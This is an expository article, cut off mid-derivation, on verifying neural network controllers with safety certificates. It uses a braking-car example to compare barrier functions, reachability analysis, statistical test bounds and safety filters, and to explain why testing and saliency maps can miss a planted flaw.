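# Human-Readable Safety Certificates for Neural Network Controllers

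## The control loop and what a safety certificate claims

A neural network controller is a neural network that steers a physical system. It takes measurements, such as the speed of a car and the distance to the car ahead, and outputs an action, such as an acceleration. Engineers train these networks instead of writing their rules by hand. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists autonomous vehicles, robotic manipulators and power systems among the uses. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) notes that learned controllers are less transparent and come without guarantees of safety. A safety certificate is a mathematical object that supplies such a guarantee. It has conditions that a person or a program can check. If the conditions hold, the controlled system never enters an unsafe state, within a stated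 model of how the system moves.

### Plant, controller, closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment: twelve numbers for a small quadrotor (position, velocity, orientation and rates of turning), two for the simplified car below. Equations of motion give the rate at which the state changes. The usual notation is x' = f(x, u), where x is the state, u is the action and the prime stands for the rate of change over time. The controller is a function π from states to actions, so u = π(x). Substituting one into the other gives the closed loop,

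x' = f(x, π(x)),

in which the state determines the action and the action changes the state. If no outside disturbance enters, the starting state then determines the whole future path.

Computers run controllers at intervals, so many authors write the loop in discrete steps, as x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)). Some proofs depend on which form is used, but the ideas are nearly the same.

Defining safety requires two more sets of states. The initial states are those where the system may start, and the unsafe states are those that count as accidents. Dawson and colleagues call a closed loop safe if no path that begins in an initial state ever enters an unsafe state.

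The network does a large amount of simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, called weights, adds a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) begins with a network that computes max(0, 2x + 1), so an input of 3 gives 7 and an input of −2 gives 0. Units are arranged in layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs, and training adjusts the weights. With enough units, such a network can approximate any continuous function. Engineers like ReLU networks as controllers for this reason, but it also means that a reviewer can infer almost nothing about what a controller will do from the fact that it is a ReLU network.

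### The braking car

The running example is a car that approaches an obstacle standing still in its lane. The state has two numbers, the distance p to the obstacle in metres and the closing speed v in metres per second. The equations of motion are

p' = −v, v' = a, with a ≥ −b and b = 5 m/s².

The distance p shrinks at the closing speed v. The controller chooses the acceleration a, and the brakes can slow the car by at most 5 m/s². The model covers only v ≥ 0, because brakes cannot push a car backwards. The initial states are all those with p between 50 and 100 and v between 0 and 20, and the unsafe states are those with p < 0. Full braking from 20 m/s takes 4 seconds and 40 metres, so even from the worst start, 50 metres away at 20 m/s, a controller can stop the car with 10 metres to spare.

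A network of just two ReLU units can drive this car:

a = max(0, v − 0.4p) − max(0, v − 0.4p + 5).

At 100 m and 20 m/s, both units give zero and the car coasts. At 60 m and 20 m/s the output is −1, which is light braking, and at 50 m and 20 m/s it is −5, which is full braking. The output is always between −5 and 0, so the network never exceeds the brake limit, whatever its inputs. From 50 m and 20 m/s, the car brakes fully for three seconds, then eases off and stops about 9 m short of the obstacle.

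That is one path from one starting state. A reviewer who has to sign off the controller needs to know whether p can ever fall below zero under this network from any of the infinitely many starting states. For two units, a page of algebra shows that it cannot, but networks in actual use are bigger. The nearest real counterpart is a cruise-control benchmark in ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition among verification tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark, whose network has five layers of 20 units and hence well over a thousand weights, too many for a page of algebra. The network takes in the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed, and it issues a new acceleration command every 0.1 s.

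Whether the system stays safe depends on the whole control loop, so facts about the network alone can't settle it. Suppose a proof shows that a network brakes at full force whenever the obstacle is nearer than 10 m. This is useful to know, but a car that passes the 10 m mark at 20 m/s still crashes, since it needs 40 m to stop. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug-dosing system, likewise distinguishes tools that verify a network in isolation from tools that analyze the network and plant together, and only tools of the second kind can establish that the system stays safe over time. Sasaki and colleagues note that most work on verifying neural networks still concerns the network in isolation.

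### Claim, assumptions, conditions

A safety certificate has three parts, and a reviewer can ask about each separately.

A safety claim specifies what will not happen, from which starting states, and for how long. In the cruise-control benchmark, the lead car starts roughly 80 to 100 m ahead and suddenly slows down. The claim is that for the next 5 seconds the gap stays above 10 m plus the distance the controlled car travels in 1.4 seconds, which comes to 52 m at its starting speed of 30 m/s. This is stronger than "no collision" because it requires a wide margin, but weaker because it covers only 5 seconds. A car that never moves satisfies p ≥ 0 forever, so guaranteeing that the car arrives somewhere requires an additional claim of a different kind.

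A certificate's guarantee applies to a real car only if its assumptions hold for that car. These assumptions include the model, meaning the equations and the numbers in them. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 3 m/s², the stopping distance from 20 m/s grows from 40 m to about 67 m, so even a flawless proof that assumes b = 5 doesn't apply. The assumptions also include limits on disturbances. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) separates uncertainty due to missing knowledge, which more measurement can reduce, from outside disturbances, which no amount of observation removes. Proofs usually set a bound on a disturbance and cover every value within it. For example, if a downhill slope may add up to 0.5 m/s² to the car's acceleration, full braking from 20 m/s takes at most about 44 m, so the car can still stop safely from the 50 m start.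 Finally, the assumptions include the range of states. A certificate for speeds up to 20 m/s doesn't cover a car that starts at 50 m and 25 m/s, which no controller can save because it needs 62.5 m to stop.

The conditions that someone checks come from a general theorem, which Abate calls a proof rule: if a function with certain properties exists, then the claim holds for the model. Mathematicians prove the rule once. The function changes from one controller to the next, and the remaining work is to confirm that it has those properties. The properties are usually inequalities that must hold at every state in a given range. Li and colleagues give the common form as F(x) > 0 for all x in a box, where F combines the plant's equations, the network and the certificate. For the braking car, the natural certificate compares the distance left with the distance the brakes need.

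### Why checking can be easier than finding

Computer scientists have a general argument for asking for a certificate. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) consider a program whose user cannot tell whether a bug has corrupted its answer. They propose that the program return, along with the answer, a witness that the user can use to confirm the answer directly.

Their first example is the problem of colouring points red or green so that every line between two points joins different colours. If such a colouring exists, it is the witness, and the user checks it by looking at each line once. Otherwise, the witness is a closed ring made of an odd number of lines. Colours would have to alternate around the ring, so with an odd number of lines they clash where it closes. The user only needs to understand why an odd ring rules out a colouring. She does not need to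 know that every uncolourable drawing contains an odd ring, or how the program found this one. McConnell and colleagues insist that a simple checking procedure is not enough if the user cannot easily understand why the witness proves the answer.

There is no general method for finding a controller's safety certificate. Dawson and colleagues write that designing one by hand takes a good deal of intuition and luck even in the best case. Abate describes a now common alternative, which is to guess a candidate from a finite sample of states, check it over the whole range of states, and use any failure to improve the next guess. The guesses can be unreliable because the proof depends only on the check.

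But the check is harder than in the colouring puzzle. There are infinitely many states, so nobody can check each one, and the inequality usually contains the neural network. Sasaki and colleagues note that verifying neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. The program of Li and colleagues computes a guaranteed lower bound on F over a box of states. Where the bound is inconclusive, it cuts the box into smaller ones and tries again, processing tens of thousands of boxes at a time on a graphics processor. Checking a certificate is therefore easier than finding one in the sense that it is a well-defined job for a machine, but it is easy enough for a person only when the certificate is short. When the certificate is long, the reviewer depends on a large program and may also want a proof checker, a small program that rechecks the larger program's proof step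 by step.

"Certificate" can also mean an official approval, such as the one that lets an airline fly a type of aircraft. A mathematical safety certificate is evidence that an authority might consider, but it is not itself an approval.

### Sound, complete, conservative

A verifier is a program that searches for a proof that a property holds for all inputs, or for a counterexample. It usually returns one of the verdicts verified, falsified or unknown. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines soundness and completeness, the two terms that describe how far one can rely on these verdicts.

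A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. For example, a braking network might work well nearly everywhere but release the brake when the car starts between 57.2 and 57.4 m away at 19 m/s or more, causing a crash. A program that simulates the car only from distances in whole metres and speeds in whole metres per second would find no crash, and it would be unsound if it then reported the network as safe. A sound verifier could answer "falsified" or "unknown" for this network, but not "verified".

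A verifier is complete if it can settle every case, given enough time. If a network stops the car 10 cm short of the obstacle from the worst starting state, a verifier that overestimates the distance travelled by half a metre cannot rule out a collision, and it will return "unknown" however long it runs. A complete verifier would eventually prove the network safe. All the methods that *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* surveys are sound, but only some are complete. Soundness matters more, because a false "verified" can put a dangerous car on the road, while an "unknown" wastes the reviewer's time.

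CORA, one of the four tools in this year's ARCH-COMP, verified the cruise-control claim in about 3 seconds, but on a spacecraft-docking benchmark it ran for 95 seconds and returned "unknown". Simulated flights looked stable, but CORA's estimate of the states the spacecraft might reach grew until it was too large to be useful. The "unknown" result is therefore not evidence that the docking controller is unsafe. Before CORA returns "falsified", it finds an unsafe run by simulation and then confirms that run with guaranteed bounds, because simulations contain rounding and step errors and cannot prove a controller safe or unsafe.

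A certificate or rule is conservative if it rejects states or actions that are in fact safe. Suppose a reviewer wants a simple test for whether full braking can still save the car, and adopts the two-second rule, p ≥ 2v, which is easy to remember and apply. The rule is correct for speeds up to 20 m/s, since the stopping distance v²/10 is then never more than 2v. At 20 m/s both distances are 40 m. At 10 m/s the rule requires 20 m but the car needs only 10 m to stop, so the rule rejects a car at 15 m that could stop with 5 m left. Abate points out that most proof rules are similarly sufficient but not necessary, so a failed search for a certificate doesn't settle whether the system is safe.

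### The kinds of certificate

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) sorts methods for checking neural control loops into sampling, certificate synthesis, and reachability analysis. Sampling alone proves nothing about the states it misses. The objects described below come from the other two categories and some newer ideas.

- A barrier function is a function h of the state, non-negative on the initial states and negative on the unsafe ones, that the closed loop cannot bring below zero. (Dawson and colleagues use the opposite sign.) The states with h ≥ 0 then form an invariant set, one that the closed loop never leaves once inside, so the guarantee has no time limit.
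- A reachable set contains every state the closed loop can get to from given starting states within a given time. The cruise-control result is of this kind, and *Vancomycert* explains the time limit: approximation errors pile up from step to step.
- A neural certificate is a certificate, often a barrier function, that is itself a neural network. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, train one so that a training error of exactly zero already amounts to the proof.
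- A certificate in the form of a short formula does the same work in a line or two that a person can read.
- A control envelope is a rule that states which actions are allowed in each state, with a proof that covers every controller that obeys it, neural or not.
- A decision tree can take the network's place altogether, as a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the state, and the proof is then about the tree.

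## Why testing and inspection cannot justify a neural controller

Engineers usually gain confidence in control software by reading and testing it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) advises manufacturers on how to show that aircraft systems are safe. According to this guidance, exhaustive testing and direct inspection were the traditional way to catch design errors, and they may still suit simple systems with few functions. For complex systems, exhaustive testing is impossible or would take too many tests, so the guidance allows manufacturers to follow a disciplined development process instead, with more rigour the worse a malfunction would be.

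### Reading a network

Suppose a programmer writes a rule by hand to brake fully whenever p < v²/10 + 5. A reviewer can compare this rule with a requirement, such as that the car must stop 5 m short of the obstacle. She recognises v²/10 as the stopping distance and 5 as the margin, and would notice if the programmer had typed v²/20.

A trained network contains no line of code that states a safety requirement, because training adjusts all the weights together until the controller does well on average over many runs. Some weights in the ARCH-COMP cruise controller may together act like a stopping distance, but a reviewer cannot easily tell which ones, or whether they do so at every speed. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) raises the same problem for the standards that govern aircraft and medical software, which rely on source code review, control-flow analysis and proofs of correctness,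 all of which assume a program that someone can read.

Process-based assurance has therefore covered only less critical learned systems. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites demonstrations that learned systems, including a network that recognises runway signs, can fit conventional aviation assurance up to level C. The levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. A network that flies the aircraft would normally belong at or near level A.

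### Small errors in a loop

Testing the network's outputs one at a time can't show that the controller is safe either. A car 41 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s can stop in 40 m by braking fully at 5 m/s². If the network brakes at 4.5 m/s² for the first two seconds, the car is then 10 m away at 11 m/s and needs 12.1 m to stop, so no controller can prevent a collision. With full braking, it would have been 11 m away at 10 m/s and could have stopped with a metre to spare. A tester comparing the network's actions with the ideal ones would find an error of 10% at each step and might well accept it. But every action changes the next state, so the errors add up. They can also carry the car into states that were rare in training, where the network's output is likely to be worse.

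Behaviour between the tested states is a separate problem, as with the brake release that whole-metre simulations missed in the previous section. Three more units are enough to plant such a flaw in the two-unit braking network:

15·max(0, v − 19.1) − 30·max(0, v − 19.5) + 15·max(0, v − 19.9).

This sum is zero at speeds up to 19.1 m/s and from 19.9 m/s upwards. Between those speeds it rises to 6 and falls back to zero. The network therefore matches the sound controller exactly at whole-number speeds. But a car that brakes from 20 m/s slows into this range, where the extra units cancel the braking, and its speed settles at about 19.6 m/s. If it starts braking 50 m from the obstacle, it hits the obstacle at that speed about two and a half seconds later.

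Testing the whole loop is much better than testing the network alone, because a single simulated run from 20 m/s would expose the flaw. But only about 4% of initial states lead to a crash, so 50 runs from random initial states would miss them all a little more than one time in ten.

### Three billion hours

A network like this can have a failure rate even though it always gives the same output for the same input. As Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, software does not wear out, but its inputs come from a random environment, and some of them trigger its faults.

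Let q be the probability that a run ends in an accident. If n runs are independent, the probability that all of them go well is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very nearly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n runs without an accident, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that q is at most 3/n, since a higher q would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. For 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.3%.

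Aviation standards are far stricter. The FAA wants any failure condition that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable", meaning an average probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this figure comes from allowing fewer than one accident per 10 million hours from all aircraft systems together, then dividing that allowance among an assumed 100 potentially fatal failure conditions. If each hour counts as one run, 3/n = 10⁻⁹ gives three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

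Nobody tests an aircraft long enough to measure the very low failure rates it must meet. Manufacturers can instead calculate those rates by combining the failure rates of redundant parts, which works if the parts fail independently, and they address design errors through the development process. Butler and Finelli doubt that the redundancy argument applies to software, because no feasible experiment could show that separately written programs fail independently at such low rates. The same doubt applies to several networks that vote on each action, especially if they learned from the same data.

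Testing many copies in parallel does not shorten the test enough. Butler and Finelli set a somewhat stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, and calculate that 10,000 copies would need 114 years on average to produce a single failure. They also examine fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. For each of six experimental programs, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take tens of thousands of years or more. A million cars each driven an hour a day would log three billion hours in about eight years, but the test would expose the public to any failures, and the count would restart each time the controller was retrained.

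Simulation is a more serious option, because a simulator running a thousand times faster than real time on 10,000 processors would complete three billion hours in under two weeks. The bound would then apply to the simulator, and it would hold for the real system only if the simulator were right about events that happen once in a billion hours. A proof depends on its model too, but it covers every state in the model, however rare.

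Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that only relatively modest claims about software reliability can be justified scientifically. Testing can support such modest claims, though. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) reports that, under certain assumptions, 4.61 million passed tests are enough to claim a failure probability below one in a million with 99% confidence. Its unoptimised test set-up ran 320 tests per second on each processor core, so one core would need about four hours.

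### What a sample can certify

A test result at this more modest level is also a kind of certificate, with a claim and assumptions that a reviewer can examine. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) designs one for customers who receive a controller as a sealed program or an online service. The tester runs N episodes, each with a new random start and new random noise. An episode fails if the controller misses its task or exceeds its safety budget, so a car that stays parked fails. The tester then uses the number of failures, k, to compute the 95% Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. With no failures, the bound is about 3/N. With two failures in 1,000 runs, it is 0.63%. The customer accepts the controller if the bound is below a threshold fixed beforehand, such as 5%.

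Scenario bounds extend the idea to quantities that someone has fitted to the sample. Suppose that in 1,000 simulated runs the closest stop was 2.1 m from the obstacle. The 2.1 was fitted to these runs, but the theory still allows a claim: with 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of further runs will stop closer than that. Fitting more numbers takes more samples. If an engineer chooses d numbers by solving a convex optimisation problem, one where every local optimum is a global one, a sufficient sample size is

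N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d),

where ε is the tolerated share of violations and 1 − β the confidence. For 100 fitted numbers, ε = 1% and 95% confidence, N is about 20,600. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) applies a scenario bound to a neural certificate, with randomly sampled states in place of runs. It optimises only the weights of the certificate's last layer, since the theorem would not apply if the other layers were adjustable. The sample size does not depend on how many numbers make up the state, and this is the method's attraction for large systems. In return, the theorem leaves open that the certificate fails in some small region.

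Conformal bounds limit the error of a prediction. Suppose a simple formula predicts how far from the obstacle the car will stop, and the tester records the formula's error on 99 fresh runs. If the 95th smallest error is 1.2 m, the error on the next run will be at most 1.2 m with probability at least 95%, whatever the formula and however the errors are distributed. A collision is then unlikely if the formula predicts a stop 3 m short of the obstacle. The bound requires only that the runs be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 runs is equally likely. The 95% is an average over possible sets of 99 test runs, so the probability for a particular set can be somewhat lower.

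Statistical bounds from test runs are valid only if those runs did not influence the controller. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) therefore uses test states that are independent of both training and model selection. Its sampled bounds cover only how often the learned policy's proposals are used and what they cost, while a theorem that holds for any policy covers feasibility and convergence. Issuing many certificates at once also calls for a correction, because some controllers will pass every test by luck. *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (2026) reports a bound of 0.003 at 95% confidence when no failures occur, which matches 3/n for 1,000 runs. Correcting the bounds so that all 28 of its certificates hold together at 95% confidence raises them, but they stay below 0.038.

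The most important assumption is that deployment resembles the test distribution. If we test the five-unit braking network in a town where one approach in a thousand begins at more than 19 m/s, 1,000 runs have a better than one-in-three chance of finding no crashes. The tester would then correctly follow the rules and report a failure rate of at most 0.3%. On a faster road where one approach in three begins just under 20 m/s, one approach in three ends in a crash. GS and colleagues try to allow for such shifts by adding noise to the controller's observations and actions and recording how much it tolerates before the bound gets too high. That covers a worn sensor or a sticky brake, but a tester can't learn much from noisy speed readings about cars that really do arrive faster.

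### A proposal to certify black boxes by law

Levy and Perl want regulators to use statistics of this kind. They object that the EU's AI Act and the American NIST risk framework both require a high-risk system to be acceptably safe without giving a number or a way to measure it. Under their proposal, a public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability δ and a domain ε, the range of input variations that the system must withstand. The developer then uses two existing sampling tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to compute an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system passes if the bound is no higher than δ.

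RoMA starts from one input that the network classifies correctly, such as a camera image of a pedestrian. It adds random disturbances within ε and records, for each disturbed image, the highest confidence that the network assigns to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after rescaling, RoMA uses the curve to calculate the probability that a score crosses a set threshold. gRoMA repeats this for many images of the same category, averages the results and adds a margin of error using Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

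Levy and Perl argue that the procedure is usable because it needs only inputs and outputs, whereas exact verifiers need the network's weights, which developers of commercial systems keep secret. They say exact verification also becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. An outside body could repeat the test without expertise in the network's internals, and after an update it would only have to sample again. Levy and Perl add that fixing δ in public forces a society to state what risk it accepts. That last argument holds only if the measured number can be trusted, and the proposal is weaker on this point.

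The best evidence for RoMA is a comparison with an exact method on aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons. RoMA's estimates differed from the true probabilities by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. That is good agreement for ordinary failure rates, but it is weak evidence of accuracy at a target of 10⁻⁹. RoMA extrapolates from a bell curve fitted to ordinary samples, and a few thousand scores cannot show that the curve still holds for one-in-a-billion events.

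Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an automatic emergency braking system, dividing the aviation figure of δ = 10⁻⁹ per hour among glare, lens damage and sensor noise. They report no measured result. They write that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance, but they do not calculate it. A margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence requires ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take about 73,000 years to test at a million images per second. If no failures occur, about 4.6 billion independent samples are enough, but that bounds the failure rate per image rather than per hour, and an hour of driving contains thousands of images that are far from independent.

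The RoMA paper acknowledges other weaknesses. The guarantee fails when the scores do not follow a bell curve, as sometimes happens. Random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic region and so certify an unsafe system, and a certificate no longer applies once conditions leave ε. RoMA is also limited for controllers because it evaluates one classification at a time and leaves the braking loop out of the calculation. The method is more convincing for a target such as one in a thousand, on a component whose inputs the tester can sample realistically.

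### The airship that never crashed

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) describe a controller that did well in testing but failed verification. They trained a neural network to steer an airship around obstacles in turbulent wind. After 1.4 million training steps, it flew an evaluation run of 30,000 steps without a crash. They expected it to be safe or almost safe, but the verifier found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The verifier searched for all such regions in 4.1 hours and found 72 with concrete counterexamples.

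The evaluation drew turbulence uniformly at random, so it almost never produced the particular gust sequences that led to dangerous behaviour. The proof had to cover every sequence within the allowed strength, so both results can be correct. The 30,000 steps were not independent trials, since each step starts where the last one ended. Even if they had been, the 3/n bound would only limit the failure rate to one in 10,000 per step. Real gusts are not independent uniform draws either, so the dangerous sequences may be more common in a storm than in the simulation. The "potentially unsafe" label includes some regions where the verifier reached its time limit without confirming a counterexample. Teuber and colleagues also proved counterexamples for aircraft and highway networks.

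### What explanations can establish

Another way to deal with an unreadable network is to explain its decisions after the fact. The most familiar tool is the saliency map, which scores how strongly each input affects the output at one state, often by measuring how fast the output changes with that input. For a camera image, the scores form a heat map over the pixels.

Such a map can miss the fault in the five-unit braking network. At 50 m and 17 m/s, the network brakes at 2 m/s². The map shows that one more metre per second would add 1 m/s² of braking and one more metre of distance would remove 0.4 m/s², so both inputs affect braking in the right direction. The sound two-unit network gives exactly the same map, because the three faulty units are inactive at 17 m/s. At 40 m and 20 m/s, the brakes are already at their limit, so a small change in either input has no effect and the map is blank,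 even though speed and distance are why the car is braking. Only a map drawn inside the narrow band of speeds where the fault appears would show something wrong, and a reviewer would have to know to look there.

Other explanations fit a simple formula to the network's outputs near one state, or train a small decision tree to imitate the network everywhere. A formula that matches the outputs at 96% of states can still leave out the flaw, and proving a property of the tree does not prove it of the network.

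Explanations are still useful for finding faults. If the map for a camera-based controller highlights the shadow of a bridge instead of the car ahead, engineers have found a problem that a crash-free test record might have hidden, and they can build new tests around it. A bad map can be a reason to reject a controller, but no number of good maps can justify one, because they leave the states in between unexamined and don't show how the car moves from one state to the next.

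## Barrier functions and invariant sets

A barrier function lets a reviewer reason about single states instead of infinitely many paths. The reviewer checks that the motion never points outwards at the edge of a well-chosen set of states, and does not have to follow the car until it stops.

Let h be a smooth function that assigns a number to every state. As the closed loop moves, h changes at some rate h'. The chain rule gives this rate: multiply the slope of h in each state variable by the rate at which that variable changes, and add up the products. The equations of motion and the controller supply those rates, so h' is itself a formula in the state, and nobody has to solve the equations to find a path. The definition of a barrier function then comes down to three conditions:

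1. h ≥ 0 at every initial state,
2. h < 0 at every unsafe state, and
3. h' ≥ 0 at every state where h = 0.

### Why the conditions imply safety

The proof is shortest with a slightly stronger version of condition 3, in which h' is strictly positive wherever h = 0. Suppose that a path starts in an initial state and reaches an unsafe state after T seconds. Then h starts at zero or above and ends below zero. Since h changes continuously, there is a last moment before T when h equals zero, after which it stays negative until T. But h' is positive at that moment, so h must be above zero just afterwards. This is a contradiction, so no such path exists. The argument works for any T, so the guarantee has no time limit.

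The states with h ≥ 0 therefore form an invariant set. Abate, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates* that this set contains every state the system can reach from the initial states, usually along with many that it never reaches.

The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo published the invariance theorem in 1942. Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated his German paper into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. The paper's third theorem is the strict version above with the sign of h reversed. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the later history. Several mathematicians rediscovered the result, including Bony and Brezis around 1970. In the 2000s Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates to prove the safety of hybrid systems, which mix continuous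 motion with sudden switches, and they too seem to have arrived at Nagumo's condition independently.

### The regularity assumption

With the weaker condition h' ≥ 0, the proof needs an extra assumption. Take h = p³ for the car. It is positive at the initial states and negative behind the obstacle. Its rate of change, h' = −3p²v, is zero when p = 0. So all three conditions hold for every controller, even one that never brakes and drives the car through the obstacle. This happens because p³ is flat at p = 0, so its rate of change there is zero whichever way the car is moving.

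The regularity assumption rules this out by requiring that the gradient of h, the list of its slopes in each state variable, is not zero anywhere on the boundary h = 0. Ames and colleagues note that an earlier paper on control barrier functions omitted this assumption, although its proof relied on it.

The weaker condition also requires the system's equations to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the rates of change at two nearby states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the states. Without this, a system can sit on the boundary and then leave the safe set even though the condition holds. For example, a quantity x that starts at zero and decreases at the rate √|x| may stay at zero forever or start falling at any moment, and both paths satisfy the equation. A ReLU network with fixed weights is Lipschitz, but a controller that switches abruptly between coasting and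 braking is not, so it needs a separate argument. *A Scalable Decentralized Event-Triggered Topology-Switching Protocol for Verifiable Safe Control* (2026) lists these two requirements and a third, that the path exists for all future time.

### The parabola of the braking car

Ames and colleagues describe a way to derive a barrier function from an emergency manoeuvre. Pick a quantity that must stay non-negative and a manoeuvre that should protect it, and let h be the lowest value that the quantity would reach if the manoeuvre began now. For the car, the quantity is the distance p and the manoeuvre is full braking. The car is closest to the obstacle when it stops, after travelling v²/(2b) metres, so

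h = p − v²/(2b) = p − v²/10.

The function h is the distance left minus the stopping distance, which is the margin in metres that would remain if full braking began now.

To find how fast the margin changes, note that p changes at the rate −v, and v²/(2b) changes at the rate 2v·a/(2b) = va/b. Therefore

h' = −v − va/b = −v(1 + a/b).

A car that coasts at 20 m/s loses 20 metres of margin per second. Braking at half strength cuts the loss to 10 metres per second, and full braking, a = −b, cuts it to zero. No action makes the margin grow. So on the boundary, where the margin is zero, a moving car satisfies h' ≥ 0 only if it brakes fully. At 20 m/s, the boundary is at 40 m.

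A reviewer can draw this on squared paper. Below, "i" marks initial states, "o" marks other states with h ≥ 0, and "x" marks states from which even full braking comes too late.

```
distance p (m)
  60 |  i  i  i  i  i  i  i  i  i  i  i
  50 |  i  i  i  i  i  i  i  i  i  i  i
  40 |  o  o  o  o  o  o  o  o  o  o  o
  30 |  o  o  o  o  o  o  o  o  o  x  x
  20 |  o  o  o  o  o  o  o  o  x  x  x
  10 |  o  o  o  o  o  o  x  x  x  x  x
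   0 |  o  x  x  x  x  x  x  x  x  x  x
     +----------------------------------
        0  2  4  6  8 10 12 14 16 18 20
                closing speed v (m/s)
```

The parabola p = v²/10 separates "o" from "x". The initial states continue upwards to 100 m, and the one nearest the parabola is the worst start, 50 m at 20 m/s.

The two-unit network from the first section can now be certified by hand. Conditions 1 and 2 hold because h is at least 10 at the initial states and negative whenever p is. For condition 3, substituting p = v²/10 makes the network's first unit compute max(0, v − 0.04v²), and v − 0.04v² is non-negative at all speeds up to 25 m/s. The network never accelerates the car, so the speed stays at or below 20 m/s. Both units are therefore active, and their difference is exactly −5, which is full braking. The derivative of h with respect to p is 1 everywhere, so the gradient is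 never zero and the regularity assumption holds. Once the car has stopped, the brakes hold it in place. The car therefore never hits the obstacle, from any initial state.

The same check finds the flaw planted in the five-unit network. At 19.5 m/s the boundary lies at about 38 m, where the extra units add 6 to the output and turn full braking into an acceleration of 1 m/s². The margin there shrinks at a rate of 23.4 m/s. The check only requires evaluating the network's output along one curve, without simulation.

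### Filtering the network's actions

A barrier function can also protect a system whose network nobody has verified. For this purpose engineers extend the condition on the boundary to the whole safe set. Ames and colleagues write it as

h' ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the set, h may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary not at all. With the simple choice α(h) = c·h, the margin can shrink no faster than exponential decay, so it never reaches zero from above. If every state has some available action that satisfies the condition, h is a control barrier function.

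The filter sits between the network and the brakes. At each moment it looks for the action closest to the network's that satisfies the inequality. This is a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance under linear constraints, and a computer can solve it very quickly. When the network's action already satisfies the inequality, the filter passes it on unchanged.

For the car, the inequality rearranges to a ≤ b(ch/v − 1). Take c = 1 per second. At 60 m and 20 m/s, the margin is 20 m and the bound is zero, so the car may coast but not accelerate. At 50 m and 20 m/s, it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. On the parabola, it must brake at the full 5 m/s². When the car is 50 m away at 19.5 m/s, the flawed five-unit network commands an acceleration of 1.5 m/s². The filter replaces this with braking at about 1.9 m/s², so the flaw no longer leads to a crash. A reviewer of the filtered system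 can ignore the network's weights and examine the formula for h, the plant and the filter's code.

The constant c sets how early the filter intervenes. With c = 10, the filter would not intervene on the same car until its margin fell to about 2 m, and would then have to brake much more abruptly. A small c gives gentler braking but overrides the network in many situations that were not dangerous.

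*Control Barrier Functions* reports several uses of such filters. In one simulation, a two-legged robot walks on stepping stones while a barrier keeps its swinging foot inside one circle and outside another until it lands. In another example, a small wheeled robot follows a second one at a fixed time gap while staying in its lane. *Control of Flight* (2026) presents a flight-control design that uses control barrier functions to enforce limits on an aircraft's control inputs and outputs.

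Ames and colleagues also prove that if the condition can be met outside the safe set too, the filter brings the system back after noise has pushed it slightly out of the set. This doesn't work for the braking car, because its margin can't grow. A car that is one metre past the parabola will hit the obstacle whatever the filter does, so designers have to build any allowance for noise into h beforehand.

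### When the controller acts in steps

The boundary check isn't enough for a controller that runs at intervals, because the system can jump from inside the set to outside it in one step without ever being on the boundary at the moment of a decision. Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, give the usual condition for discrete time. In the notation used here, it is

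h(next state) ≥ h(state) − γ(h(state)),

where γ is an increasing function that is always smaller than its argument. A step can therefore use up part of the margin but never all of it. The proof is simpler than before and needs no regularity assumption: if h is non-negative now, it is non-negative after one step, hence after two, and so on.

Suppose that the car's controller holds each command for 0.1 s. Working out h after one step gives

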